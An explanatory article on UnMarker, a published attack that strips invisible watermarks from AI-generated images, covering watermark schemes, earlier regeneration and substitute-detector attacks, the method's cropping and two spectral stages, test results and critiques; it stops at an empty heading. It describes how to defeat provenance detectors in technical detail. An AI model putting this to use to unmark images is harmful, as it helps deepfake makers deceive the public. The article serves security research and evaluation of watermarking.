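# UnMarker and the removal of invisible watermarks from AI-generated images

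## Image watermarks and the attacks on them before UnMarker

UnMarker is a method for removing the invisible watermarks that companies hide in AI-generated images. Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo posted a paper on it in May 2024 and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) tests the method on seven published watermarking schemes, without inside knowledge of the schemes or access to their detectors' output. After the attack, each detector recognised fewer than half of the marked images. Two of the seven schemes, Tree-Ring and StegaStamp, had a reputation for surviving attacks of this kind.

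### How a provider marks its images

The first tools for spotting AI-generated pictures looked for flaws, such as reflections that differ between a person's two eyes. Those tools do poorly on images from generators outside their training data, and better generators leave fewer flaws. In defensive watermarking, the company that runs the generator (the provider) instead hides a signal in every image before handing it over, and can later check a suspicious picture for that signal.

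A watermarking scheme has a watermark, an encoder and a detector. The watermark is usually a string of bits that is the same for every image a provider releases, though some designs give each user a different string. The encoder, which embeds the string in the image, can be a separate neural network that alters finished images or the generator itself, modified to mark everything it produces. The detector extracts a string from an image and compares it with the provider's. The watermark survives recompression, format conversion and metadata stripping because it is in the pixels, not the file's metadata, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out.

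Watermarking relies on the assumption that anyone who wants a convincing fake must use a provider's service, which returns a marked image, because few companies have the data and computing power to train a first-rate image generator. This assumption has never held completely, because Stable Diffusion is open source and anyone who runs a copy can leave the watermark out. Where it does hold, attackers have the marked image but no unmarked version of it, and they cannot inspect the encoder. If the provider reserves its detector for trusted partners, they also cannot check whether an attempt at removal worked.

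### How a detector decides

Detectors do not insist on a perfect match, because ordinary handling such as cropping or saving as a JPEG garbles some of the bits. They count matching bits and apply a threshold. The usual assumption is that an unmarked photograph yields random bits, each with an even chance of matching. The probability that at least $k$ of $n$ bits match by luck is then

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\frac{1}{2^n}.$$

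The provider decides what false alarm rate it will tolerate and sets the threshold to the smallest $k$ that keeps the rate under that limit. Suppose the watermark has 100 bits and the limit is 1%. In an unmarked image, 62 or more bits match about 1.05% of the time, which is slightly over the limit. 63 or more match about 0.6% of the time, so the threshold is 63.

Shorter messages need a larger share of correct bits for detection, because a high share is more likely to occur by chance when there are fewer bits. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) required 23 of 32 bits (72%) for some schemes and 59 of 96 (61%) for another.

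An attacker therefore does not need to erase the whole message. With 100 bits, reducing the number of matching bits to 62 is enough, even though 62 is well above the 50 expected by chance. With a 1% false-alarm limit, a platform that checked a million genuine photographs would wrongly flag about 10,000 of them. Tightening the limit to 0.1% raises the 100-bit threshold to 66, so the attacker has to change slightly fewer bits.

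### Images as sums of waves

Along one row of pixels in a photograph, brightness changes gradually across a clear sky and rapidly across hair or grass. The Fourier transform is a mathematical operation that rewrites this pattern of brightness as a sum of regular waves, some slow and some fast. For a whole picture, the waves run in every direction.

Each wave has a frequency, which is how quickly the brightness alternates. Its amplitude is how strongly that frequency is present across the whole image, and its phase is where the crests fall. The phases largely determine what is where in the picture, so they vary greatly from one image to the next, while amplitudes are much more alike. Kassis and Hengartner compare two images of different things and find the same general pattern in both. The amplitudes are high at low frequencies and fall as the frequency rises, because real objects consist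 mostly of smooth surfaces with relatively few sharp edges.

Watermark designers have worked with frequencies since the 1990s, partly because simple edits have predictable effects there. Shifting an image sideways changes the phases of its frequencies but leaves their amplitudes almost unchanged, and rotating it rotates the frequency pattern by the same angle. Older schemes wrote a signature into a few frequencies by fixed rules, but ordinary post-processing can remove it. Newer schemes use trained neural networks to hide and read the watermark.

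### Marks that leave the picture alone and marks that change it

A non-semantic watermark leaves the image looking the same as its unmarked version. HiDDeN (2018), an early neural example, jointly trained an encoder to embed a message and a decoder to recover it after simulated JPEG compression and cropping. Stable Signature (2023) builds the watermark into the generator. Many generators compose a picture in a compressed form and then use a decoder network to turn it into pixels. Stable Signature retrains that network so that every image it produces contains the provider's bits.

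A semantic watermark may alter the content or structure of the picture, and Tree-Ring is the standard example. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from an array of random noise and gradually removing the noise. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt. *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) puts the mark into that starting noise. The provider draws the noise, takes its Fourier transform, and overwrites a disc at the centre, where the low frequencies are, with a secret pattern called the key. It then transforms the array back and runs the generator as usual.

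The method is named after the version whose key is a set of concentric rings. Each ring has a single value, so the key should stay readable when the picture is rotated. The values come from the same bell curve as ordinary noise, because a key too unlike noise could spoil the generated images.

To check a picture, the provider runs the diffusion process backwards and obtains an estimate of the starting noise. This works well enough even without the original prompt. The provider takes the Fourier transform of the estimate and measures its average distance from the key:

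$$d = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M}\left|k_i^* - \mathcal{F}(x_T')_i\right|$$

Here $M$ is the disc, $k^*$ the key and $\mathcal{F}(x_T')$ the transform of the recovered noise. If the distance is small enough, the image is considered marked. Wen and colleagues also give a statistical test. The noise recovered from a natural photograph looks like ordinary random noise, so one can calculate the probability that it would be this close to the key by chance.

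Tree-Ring adds nothing to a finished image and shows up only as minor differences in the scene's layout, so Wen and colleagues called it the first truly invisible watermark. That claim was slightly too strong, because averaging many Tree-Ring images reveals a faint ripple common to them whatever they depict, according to *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking* (2024), which appeared the month after UnMarker. Tree-Ring also carries little information. Its detector cannot reliably distinguish one key from another, according to work reviewed in *Hidden in the Noise* (2024), so a provider could not give each of many users a separate key.

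*StegaStamp* (Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng, 2019) was designed to hide web links in printed photographs for phone cameras to read, not to mark AI-generated images. Its encoder takes a finished image and a 100-bit message and computes a faint overlay to add to the image. HiDDeN's training had covered only digital damage, while StegaStamp's simulated the effects of photographing a print: skewed perspective, blur, shifted colours, camera noise and compression. On 1,890 real photographs of prints and screens, the decoder read 98.7% of the bits correctly on average.

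The drawback is that people can sometimes see the mark. Zhao and colleagues compared watermarked images with their originals on a standard measure of pixel similarity, where higher scores mean a closer match. StegaStamp scored 28.5, while three other schemes scored between 39 and 42. They also noticed blurring in StegaStamp's images. They class StegaStamp as a pixel-level scheme because it modifies finished images, whereas Kassis and Hengartner call it semantic because it changes the picture's textures and structure. Kassis and Hengartner add that a generator's users never see the unmarked version, so an altered texture doesn't reveal the watermark.

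### Regeneration attacks

In June 2023, Zhao and colleagues proposed a simple attack that adds random noise to a marked image to drown out the watermark, then uses a generative model to rebuild a clean picture. Because the model has learned what pictures look like but nothing about the watermark, it restores most of the picture without the mark. The attack removed more than 99% of the watermarks on three of the four schemes they tested. Removing the fourth, StegaStamp, required a diffusion model and a lot of noise, which lowered the quality of the images.

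They also proved that for one class of watermark no detector could do better. Let $\Delta$ be the distance in pixel values between the marked and unmarked image, $\sigma$ the amount of added noise, and $L$ a factor for how far the attacker's representation of the image stretches or shrinks that distance. Any detector with false-alarm rate $\epsilon_1$ must then miss at least this share of marked images, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution:

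$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-\epsilon_1) - \frac{L\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

If the noise is as large as the mark ($L\Delta = \sigma$), any detector limited to a 1% false alarm rate, including one not yet invented, misses at least 91% of marked images. The guarantee weakens quickly as the mark grows, and the minimum falls to 25% when the mark is three times the size of the noise. The attacker can add more noise, but the rebuilt picture then differs more from the original.

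Watermark designers can therefore avoid the proof's conclusion by changing the picture more. A Tree-Ring image can differ from its unmarked counterpart in its whole composition, which makes $\Delta$ very large. *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion using the distance between the whole population of marked images and the whole population of unmarked ones. The closer the two populations are, the more errors any detector must make after regeneration. In the paper's experiments, regeneration defeated the subtle marks, but Tree-Ring held up well.

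### Attacks that needed more access

Saberi and colleagues broke Tree-Ring by another method. They trained a substitute detector on marked and unmarked images, then made small changes to a marked image until the substitute classified it as unmarked. The same changes also made the real detector miss the watermark. Against StegaStamp, the attack needed changes six times as large, which might be visible.

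The attack needs unmarked images for training, and a provider that marks everything it releases leaves none to collect. Other attacks of the period had similar requirements. WEVADE, from 2023, repeatedly adjusts an image according to the detector's output. Lukas and colleagues did not need that output but assumed access to a generator similar to the provider's. A proposal from March 2024 trained 40 to 100 substitute detectors. Its tests used substitutes built on the same scheme as the target and left out semantic watermarks. Kassis and Hengartner conclude that regeneration was the only practical attack available that was both black-box (requiring no knowledge of the scheme) and query-free (requiring no access to the detector's output). That seems fair if the provider keeps its detector private, but less so if the public can query it.

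### The WAVES benchmark

Each of these teams had used its own images and measure of success, which made their results hard to compare. In January 2024 Bang An, Mucong Ding and colleagues, most of them at the University of Maryland, published *WAVES* (2024), which tested three watermarking schemes against the same 26 attacks. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) calls it the first comprehensive benchmark of its kind. The table shows the share of watermarked images that the detector still recognised after each attack, averaged over the attack strengths tested, with the false alarm rate held to 0.1%.

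| Attack in *WAVES* | Stable Signature | Tree-Ring | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 79% | 93% | 100% |
| Rotation | 59% | 38% | 36% |
| One diffusion regeneration | 0% | 61% | 94% |
| Four regenerations in a row | 0% | 44% | 91% |
| Substitute detector, with the generator's own unmarked images | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Substitute detector, with unmarked images from elsewhere | 100% | 100% | 100% |

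Regeneration removed Stable Signature's watermark but barely affected StegaStamp's. The last two rows show how much the substitute-detector attack depended on data that an outsider would not have. Rotation worked surprisingly well, even against Tree-Ring's ring-shaped pattern, but Zhao and colleagues had set it aside as impractical because anyone can see that a picture is tilted and straighten it before running the detector.

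The studies disagree about Tree-Ring. An and colleagues, contradicting Zhao and colleagues, state that it is not robust to regeneration and that a single pass can seriously damage the watermark while keeping reasonable image quality. Kassis and Hengartner cite the same benchmark but conclude that Tree-Ring is damaged only when the image is distorted too much for the attack to count as successful. Part of the disagreement comes from how the teams measured detection. Saberi and colleagues used a score averaged over all possible thresholds, which can stay high even when detection at a strict false-alarm limit falls sharply. By early 2024, Tree-Ring was probably weaker than its reputation suggested, and StegaStamp was better evidence that a watermark could withstand an attacker with no special access.

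Researchers also disagreed about how much that mattered. Soheil Feizi, who led the Maryland work with Saberi, told Wired in 2023, "We don't have any reliable watermarking at this point." In the same article, *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them*, Tom Goldstein, a co-author of Tree-Ring, said, "It's OK to have a system that can only detect some things." Goldstein saw watermarking as a way to catch low-effort fakes. Zhao and colleagues wanted researchers and industry to move to semantic watermarks, and An and colleagues suggested that StegaStamp's training on simulated damage might show how to build sturdier watermarks.

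## How UnMarker works

Kassis and Hengartner posted the first version of their UnMarker paper on 14 May 2024 and a revised version on 22 November 2024. UnMarker is based on an argument about where in an image any durable watermark has to be, and it damages that part of the image as much as it can without making a visible difference. Regeneration attacks, by contrast, try to obscure a watermark with noise, and substitute-detector attacks look for weaknesses in a particular detector.

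### What the attacker has

The attacker in the paper wants a realistic fake from a provider's generator, without the watermark and with no loss of quality. They can request watermarked images from the generator but can't see how it produces them. They know nothing about the watermarking scheme and have no similar generator, no unmarked images from the provider and no other data for training. They can rent a powerful machine for a short time, but not long enough to train a large model. UnMarker needs up to five minutes per image on one data-centre graphics processor. It also uses a ready-made neural network that scores how different two images look to people.

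The attacker also cannot query the detector. Kassis and Hengartner impose this restriction because recent announcements suggested that providers would reserve their detectors for employees and trusted companies, and because earlier attacks had shown that watermarks are vulnerable when the public can query the detector.

### Where a watermark can be

Because a detector has limited computing power and must work on any image, Kassis and Hengartner infer that it checks the same finite set of properties every time, which they call the universal carrier. An image counts as marked if the values of these properties match the watermark's pattern. The pattern has to be fairly specific, or unmarked photographs would match it by accident, so small changes to the right properties should be enough to break the match. The attacker needs to know which properties to change but not the pattern itself, just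 as someone jamming a radio broadcast needs to know its frequency but not its message.

To identify the carrier, they start from three requirements that watermark designers widely accept. A scheme must work on pictures of anything, must not leave unnatural artefacts, and must survive ordinary handling such as cropping, blurring and compression. They then consider the possible carriers one at a time:

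- **Pixel values (H1).** These differ enormously between pictures. Forcing them into a fixed pattern would require large, visible changes to some images. An encoder could hide large changes by scattering them or putting them in the background, but noise or cropping would then destroy the mark.
- **Local changes (H2).** An encoder could alter how quickly brightness varies in one region. What counts as a natural rate there depends on what the region shows, so this has the same problem as pixel values.
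- **Phases (H3).** These also depend too much on what the picture shows.

Only the spectral amplitudes of the whole image remain as a place to embed the watermark. Every part of the image contributes to them, so they hardly depend on any particular pixel. They also follow a similar curve in all realistic images, so an encoder can make changes of about the same size in any image.

The last hypothesis (H4) is that non-semantic schemes mainly use high frequencies and semantic schemes mainly use low ones. Most of a picture's energy is at low frequencies, so an encoder has to make a substantial change there for a detector to pick up. A non-semantic scheme can't do that without altering the picture. High frequencies carry little energy, so a small change there makes a large proportional difference, and existing edges help hide it. When Kassis and Hengartner compare a Stable Signature image with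 its unmarked original, the differences follow wrinkles, hair, a moustache and the outlines of objects.

StegaStamp's changes cover the whole image and, in one enlarged area, look like faint wrinkles. Comparing marked and unmarked images would be uninformative for Tree-Ring, because the two can show different scenes. The paper's evidence that Tree-Ring uses low frequencies is that attacking those frequencies works against it.

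### The high-frequency stage

The attacker doesn't know which amplitudes a given detector checks, so UnMarker tries to change all of them. Starting from the marked image $x_w$, it searches for an image with the most different spectrum that still looks the same:

$$x_{nw} = \underset{x'}{\arg\max}\; \ell_F(x_w, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell_d(x_w, x') \le t$$

Here $\ell_F$ measures the difference between the two spectra, $\ell_d$ measures the visible difference, and $t$ is the largest visible difference allowed. The search adjusts the image in many small steps. A penalty applies only when the visible difference exceeds $t$ and pushes it back down, so the search can change the image right up to that limit.

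For high frequencies, the spectral measure is the Direct Fourier Loss:

$$\mathrm{DFL}(x, y) = \lVert FT(x) - FT(y) \rVert_1$$

$FT$ is the Fourier transform. The $L_1$ norm adds up the sizes, not the squares, of the differences at all frequencies, and this affects where the changes go. As a toy example, suppose an image has only four frequency bands and the squared size of the change can total 4. This kind of limit is realistic because UnMarker limits the squared change to the pixels as well as the perceptual difference, and the total squared change is the same in pixels as in frequencies, apart from a constant factor.

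| | Band 1 (lowest) | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 (highest) | Total squared size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original amplitude | 100 | 10 | 2 | 1 | – | – |
| Change spread evenly | 1 (1%) | 1 (10%) | 1 (50%) | 1 (100%) | 4 | 4 |
| Change put in one band | 2 (2%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Spreading the change evenly across the frequency bands gives the highest score, so the loss favours changes of similar size in every band. These barely affect the strong low frequencies but can double or wipe out the weak high ones. If H4 is right, non-semantic watermarks are in the bands that change most relative to their original strength.

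The perceptual measure sometimes misses single pixels that stand out from their surroundings, so UnMarker also limits the squared change to prevent them.

### The low-frequency stage

In the toy example, changing the lowest band by 50% would take a change of 50, whose square, 2,500, is 625 times the allowance. A larger allowance wouldn't solve the problem either, because when the search adjusts every pixel separately, neighbouring pixels move in different directions and the result is mostly high-frequency noise. Kassis and Hengartner argue that restricting the Direct Fourier Loss to low frequencies would also fail, because the search would make large changes in one region until it reached the visual limit.

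UnMarker's second stage uses filters instead. A basic blur filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. This multiplies the image's spectrum by the filter's, which changes the image's frequencies systematically. But because the weights are the same everywhere, a blur strong enough to damage a semantic watermark would also ruin the picture's edges.

Guided filters blur less where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, which protects edges. But they follow a fixed rule about pixel differences that does not account for what people notice. Even when Kassis and Hengartner used guided filters strong enough to spoil the picture, the StegaStamp and Tree-Ring detectors still recognised every image as watermarked.

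UnMarker gives each pixel its own set of weights, which the search learns for each image. The perceptual measure steers strong filtering towards regions where people are unlikely to notice it, and UnMarker keeps the guided filter's rule about edges as a safeguard. It applies several filters of different shapes in a row because the watermark's pattern can run in different directions in different pictures. It also adjusts individual pixels before filtering, and the filters smear these adjustments into gradual changes across neighbouring pixels.

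This stage needs a different measure of success, so Kassis and Hengartner combine two losses. One is a patch-average loss, which divides the image into small patches and compares each patch's average value with its average in the marked image. If one pixel becomes brighter and its neighbour becomes darker by the same amount, the average stays the same. The score therefore reflects only changes that neighbouring pixels share, and every patch can contribute to it.

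The search could raise the patch-average loss by brightening all the pixels in a patch equally, but that would leave the variation between them, and the watermark, intact. UnMarker therefore adds a smoothing term that pulls each pixel towards the median of its surroundings, which flattens the gradual variations that carry the mark. Smoothing alone would not be enough, since the medians could stay close to those of the marked image.

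The filters are essential. The StegaStamp detector found the watermark in 43% of images when UnMarker used them, but in every image when it used the same losses without them.

An attacker who doesn't know whether a scheme is semantic has to run both stages. According to Kassis and Hengartner, the low-frequency stage does little against non-semantic marks because those marks depend on sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and this stage mostly makes gradual changes.

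### What the crop adds

UnMarker first trims the borders of the image slightly. This defeats schemes that store the watermark in particular places instead of in the spectrum. It also weakens spectral watermarks, because an encoder that spreads its changes over the whole picture puts some of them in the background. The two later stages can then distort the image less. The crop matters most for small images, which have few edges near the centre where a non-semantic mark could be hidden.

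The crop also accounts for much of UnMarker's effect against Tree-Ring. In these tests, the detector recognised an image if the distance between the recovered noise and the key was at most 71. The paper reports the inverse of this distance. Converted back, its figures give about 45 before any attack and about 65 after the crop alone, roughly three quarters of the way to the threshold. When Kassis and Hengartner ran both spectral stages without the crop, the detector still recognised 98% of the images. They found that a larger visual allowance or a longer search could defeat Tree-Ring without cropping, but with a risk of visible artefacts.

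Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, object that the UnMarker paper doesn't adequately explain why cropping helps against semantic watermarks. They note that the paper mentions the crop only in the experiments, not in the description of the main method. They suggest that Tree-Ring's signal is strongest near the edges of the image. Kassis and Hengartner similarly say that a considerable part of Tree-Ring's mark is in the background. Both explanations fit poorly with the idea that a robust watermark is a collective property of the whole image, because trimming the borders should then have only a small effect.

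### How well the argument holds up

One of the seven schemes tested does not fit the spectral account. Kassis and Hengartner call it Yu2, and it is a 2021 design by Yu and colleagues that trains a generator on marked images so that the generator's output inherits the mark. The two spectral stages together left its detection rate at 100%, while the crop alone reduced it to zero. Kassis and Hengartner conclude that Yu2 puts its watermark in particular places in the image, and that this makes it fragile, as H1 predicts.

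That is consistent with the paper's argument, which covers only robust schemes. But in the paper's tests, Yu2 survived blurring, JPEG compression and coarser pixel values, and failed only under cropping. The case against spatial watermarks therefore depends heavily on cropping. If a designer made a spatial watermark that survived cropping, UnMarker's spectral stages might not remove it.

Some schemes that survive most edits fail when someone rotates the picture, although rotation doesn't change how much fast or slow variation the picture contains overall. Kassis and Hengartner attribute this to training. The networks learn to use amplitudes, without being designed to, because their watermarks have to survive the edits used in training. If those edits don't include rotation, a detector may also learn to depend on the picture's orientation. This explanation is plausible, but it means that a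 trained detector can rely on properties other than overall amplitudes. Rotation is still only weak evidence against H4, because a detector that looked for certain amplitudes in certain directions would also miss the watermark in a rotated picture.

The success of the high-frequency stage doesn't show whether the watermark was in the amplitudes, the phases or both, because the Direct Fourier Loss responds to changes in either. This is an inference from the formula, not a finding of the paper. The Fourier transform gives a complex number for each frequency, which contains both the amplitude and the phase. The loss subtracts these complex numbers, so changing a phase also raises the score. In the toy example, shifting the phase of the highest band by 60 degrees would leave its amplitude at 1 but add 1 to the score, as much as doubling the amplitude would.

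Kassis and Hengartner designed the low-frequency stage to disturb phases less, since phase changes are easier to see. Its filters are symmetric, so they leave phases mostly unchanged. But its losses compare pixel averages and medians, not amplitudes. Its success is good evidence that gradual, widespread changes defeat semantic watermarks, but it doesn't show that amplitudes are the only possible carrier. A more direct test would change the amplitudes while keeping the phases fixed, and then do the reverse.

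*DeMark* (2026), a later attack that is also black-box and query-free, locates the weakness in the latent representation, the compressed description of an image inside a neural network. It suppresses the parts of that description that carry the watermark and then reconstructs the image. This account may be compatible with UnMarker's, because changing the latent representation also changes the spectrum of the reconstructed image.

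H4 has better support than the claim about amplitudes. Iqbal (2026), in *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking*, put a HiDDeN mark and then a StegaStamp mark into the same 50 images and ran UnMarker's stages separately. After the high-frequency stage, bit accuracy was 96% for StegaStamp and 60% for HiDDeN, close to the 58% that HiDDeN's decoder scores on unmarked images. After the low-frequency stage, it was 64% for StegaStamp and 88% for HiDDeN. Each stage mainly damaged the type of watermark expected under H4, although the low-frequency stage also lowered HiDDeN's accuracy by about ten percentage points. The experiment covers only one scheme of each type.

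### Whether future schemes could escape

Kassis and Hengartner think it unlikely that anyone could design a watermark that UnMarker or a similar attack would not defeat. They argue that robust schemes will always have to use spectral amplitudes, for the reasons above. Regeneration attacks provably remove subtle marks, so only low-frequency, semantic marks could be strong enough. These must not spoil the picture or overly restrict what the generator can produce. They consider StegaStamp and Tree-Ring already close to those limits, and UnMarker defeats both. A stronger mark would have to change the content even more, which they think would make it impractical.

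This depends first on the elimination argument being complete. The argument covers pixel values, local changes, phases and amplitudes separately, but a neural network can compute quantities that combine them, and some combination might be stable enough to carry a watermark. Tree-Ring's detector already examines the recovered noise, which is more complicated than measuring the picture's amplitudes.

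The argument also assumes that larger changes to the content would make images worse or less varied, which is probably its weakest premise. Tree-Ring makes very large changes without making the picture look worse. The claim about semantic watermarks is a judgement based on two schemes, not a theorem like Zhao and colleagues' result about subtle watermarks.

A third premise is that providers can't recover the watermark after an attack. Kassis and Hengartner tested a defence that uses a diffusion model to clean the attacked image before the detector reads it. Detection fell further, to 15% for StegaStamp and 16% for Tree-Ring. They take this as evidence that UnMarker destroys the watermark instead of masking it. They did not test a detector trained on attacked images, because producing enough examples would have taken too long, but they expect it would fail because there is no watermark left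 to find. But they also report that after the full attack, StegaStamp's detector still read 61.5% of the bits correctly on average, above the 50% expected by chance, so a retrained detector might still find traces of the watermark.

Kassis and Hengartner discuss watermarking schemes designed for one kind of picture. For example, a generator could add a particular brand of glasses to every face and put the watermark in the glasses, so an attacker would need to know where to look. They doubt that this would help much, since providers would also offer general-purpose generators and attackers would use those.

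Iqbal proposes combining a semantic and a non-semantic watermark, so that an attacker has to remove both. The full version of UnMarker already attacks both kinds, in two stages. In Iqbal's tests, running the stages in sequence reduced bit accuracy to 57–62% for HiDDeN and 59–69% for StegaStamp. When StegaStamp was embedded last, its average bit accuracy stayed at 66% or higher. That would be enough for detection with a 100-bit message and a 1% false-alarm limit, so one of the two marks might still be usable in many images. The low-frequency stage also visibly distorted some faces. Iqbal concludes that layering makes removal harder but is not a complete solution.

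## What the tests showed, and what later studies add

Kassis and Hengartner tested UnMarker on seven schemes with public code, using 100 random images for each. They also asked companies for access to their commercial systems but got no reply. Besides the schemes described above, the seven include Yu1 and PTW. Like Yu2, both mark images made by GANs, an older kind of image generator than the diffusion models behind Stable Signature and Tree-Ring.

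For the six schemes that hide a string of bits, the UnMarker paper set each threshold so that random bits would pass less than 1% of the time. At least 61% of the bits must match for Yu1, which hides 128 bits, and 73% for HiDDeN, which hides 30. The paper let Tree-Ring's detector wrongly flag 2% of unmarked images. The original Tree-Ring paper used 1%, and the looser limit makes the attacker's task harder.

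Without any attack, every detector recognised all 100 images. But ordinary edits cut detection below 50% for three of the schemes. A slight crop reduced it to zero for Yu2, a moderate blur to 5% for HiDDeN, and coarser pixel values to 46% for PTW. UnMarker's success against these three is therefore weak evidence of its strength. Its results on Yu1, Stable Signature, StegaStamp and Tree-Ring matter more, because those four survived every realistic edit in the tests.

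### Results stage by stage

The table shows the share of images that each detector still recognised. The first five schemes are non-semantic and the last two semantic.

| Scheme | Crop only | Crop and high-frequency stage | Crop and low-frequency stage | Both stages, no crop | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu1 | 100% | 33% | 100% | 100% | 31% |
| Yu2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| HiDDeN | 100% | 1% | 98% | 66% | 0% |
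| PTW | 100% | 11% | 100% | 6% | 11% |
| Stable Signature | 100% | 4% | 100% | 9% | 4% |
| StegaStamp | 100% | 100% | 43% | 59% | 43% |
| Tree-Ring | 100% | 99% | 55% | 98% | 40% |

These results support H4, the hypothesis that non-semantic marks are mainly at high frequencies and semantic marks at low ones. Leaving aside Yu2, which the crop alone defeated, the high-frequency stage broke every non-semantic scheme but neither of the semantic ones. The low-frequency stage did almost the reverse, although it left Tree-Ring's detection rate slightly above 50%.

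Bit accuracy is a stricter test than detection rate, because a detector can misread many bits and still detect the watermark. StegaStamp's bit accuracy was 94% after the crop alone and 95% after the crop and the high-frequency stage, so that stage did no measurable damage to the watermark. Stable Signature's bit accuracy was 98% after the crop, with or without the low-frequency stage.

Detection of Tree-Ring fell from 55% to 40% when the attack also included the high-frequency stage. Kassis and Hengartner infer that a small part of its mark is at high frequencies. They may be right, but a 15-point gap is close to what chance could produce with 100 images.

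UnMarker depends on cropping more than the name "universal attack" suggests. Without the crop, at the strength tested, its two spectral stages defeated only PTW and Stable Signature. Detection rates for the other five schemes stayed above 50%, including 59% for StegaStamp, even though the paper describes the uncropped attack on StegaStamp as successful. Cropping takes an attacker very little effort, so it is a fair part of the method.

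UnMarker needs the crop to remove the Yu1 and HiDDeN watermarks, partly because these schemes mark very small images. Without a crop, the spectral stages reduced Yu1's bit accuracy from 98% to 73%, still above the 61% needed for detection.

### Comparison with regeneration

Kassis and Hengartner ran a diffusion regeneration attack on the same schemes, with and without a crop. This table gives the results with the crop, which is the fairer comparison. LPIPS runs from 0 to 1, and a lower score means the attacked image looks more like the watermarked one.

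| Scheme | Detected after UnMarker | LPIPS, UnMarker | Detected after regeneration | LPIPS, regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu1 | 31% | 0.15 | 8% | 0.18 |
| Yu2 | 0% | 0.10 | 3% | 0.17 |
| HiDDeN | 0% | 0.08 | 0% | 0.19 |
| PTW | 11% | 0.14 | 16% | 0.25 |
| Stable Signature | 4% | 0.05 | 0% | 0.31 |
| StegaStamp | 43% | 0.08 | 95% | 0.33 |
| Tree-Ring | 40% | 0.10 | 79% | 0.31 |

UnMarker and regeneration remove non-semantic watermarks about equally well, except on Yu1, where regeneration is clearly better. UnMarker does better against semantic schemes. Regeneration without a crop left detection at 100% for StegaStamp and 99% for Tree-Ring. A simpler kind of regeneration, at its most destructive, lowered Tree-Ring detection to 67%, but it smoothed the images so heavily that some looked like cartoons.

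UnMarker also has a lower LPIPS score than regeneration on every scheme. The paper treats 0.15 as the point where changes start to show, and UnMarker never exceeds it. That cut-off is stricter than the 0.2 used in earlier work it cites. At 0.2, regeneration would pass on Yu1, Yu2 and HiDDeN too.

The LPIPS comparison probably favours UnMarker somewhat, because its search explicitly limits a closely related measure. Kassis and Hengartner report a version of LPIPS that the search doesn't use, which reduces this problem but may not eliminate it. On FID, which compares the whole set of attacked images with the whole set of marked ones, regeneration did better for five of the seven schemes. They give FID less weight because it doesn't measure individual images. In their sample pictures, regeneration did change details that matter in a portrait, giving one face extra teeth and removing the freckles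 from another.

Later work casts doubt on whether a low LPIPS score guarantees good image quality. Iqbal ran UnMarker on 25 photographs of faces and 25 of everyday scenes, and found that faces with a score of about 0.15 could be considerably distorted, while objects with similar scores looked better. Iqbal sometimes allowed the low-frequency stage extra distortion, so these images may be worse than those the original attack would produce. The distortion still matters because faces are what a maker of deepfakes would most want to keep intact.

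*DeMark* says UnMarker noticeably reduces image quality and takes up to five minutes per image, but this criticism is a single sentence that relies on earlier papers. *DeMark*'s own attack reduced average detection to 33% across eight schemes. Those schemes did not include StegaStamp or Tree-Ring, so the average can't be compared with UnMarker's results on semantic watermarks.

The complaint about speed is accurate. Iqbal's low-frequency stage alone took about four minutes per image. Kassis and Hengartner put the rental price of a suitable machine at about $33 an hour, or at most $2.75 per image. That wouldn't stop someone who needs one convincing fake, but at five minutes each, 10,000 images would take one processor about five weeks.

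### Is a detector below 50% useless?

Kassis and Hengartner say that UnMarker leaves all seven schemes "useless", because none keeps what they call a Security Advantage. A scheme has this advantage only if it detects more than half of watermarked images. They reason that people run a detector only on suspicious pictures, and that without other information a suspicious picture is equally likely to be real or fake. Tossing a coin would catch half of the fakes, so they consider a detector that catches fewer a waste of money. They acknowledge that the detector mislabels far fewer real pictures than a coin would, but consider this irrelevant to security.

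This argument is weak because it ignores false alarms. A coin toss would also flag half of all real pictures, whereas these detectors were set to flag only 1–2% of them.

Take the paper's assumption that half of suspicious images are fake, and suppose that every fake is a StegaStamp image attacked with UnMarker. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the probability that a flagged image is fake is

$$P(\text{fake} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.43}{0.43 + 0.01} \approx 98\%.$$

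After the attack, an image flagged by Tree-Ring, which has a 2% false alarm rate, still has a 95% chance of being fake, compared with 50% if a coin toss decided which images to flag. UnMarker mainly makes a negative result less informative. Before the attack, an unflagged image almost certainly did not come from the provider, but afterwards one has a 37% chance of being fake under StegaStamp and a 38% chance under Tree-Ring.

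The 50% test makes more sense from the attacker's side. An attacker has a 57% chance of evading the detector with one StegaStamp image. With two images, the chance that at least one evades it is 82%, if the results are independent. A provider could not rely on such a detector to stop a determined faker, though a positive result would still be good evidence.

The detection rates for the two semantic schemes are also too close to 50% to say confidently that they fall below it. StegaStamp's rate of 43% on 100 images has a 95% confidence interval of about 34–53%, so its true rate could be above half. Tree-Ring's interval is about 31–50%.

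Both results are also sensitive to the threshold. After the full attack, StegaStamp's detector read an average of 61.5 of 100 bits correctly, below the 63 needed for detection. Lowering the threshold to 60 would probably let it recognise more than half of the attacked images, but would raise the theoretical false alarm rate from 0.6% to 2.8%. Tree-Ring's average score, the inverse of the distance from the key, was 0.0140, just below the threshold of 0.0141.

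In the meta-review printed with the paper, the symposium's program committee praised UnMarker's effectiveness against multiple schemes and the insight from the spectral analysis. The committee did not raise these points or list any other concerns.

### Attempts to repair the image

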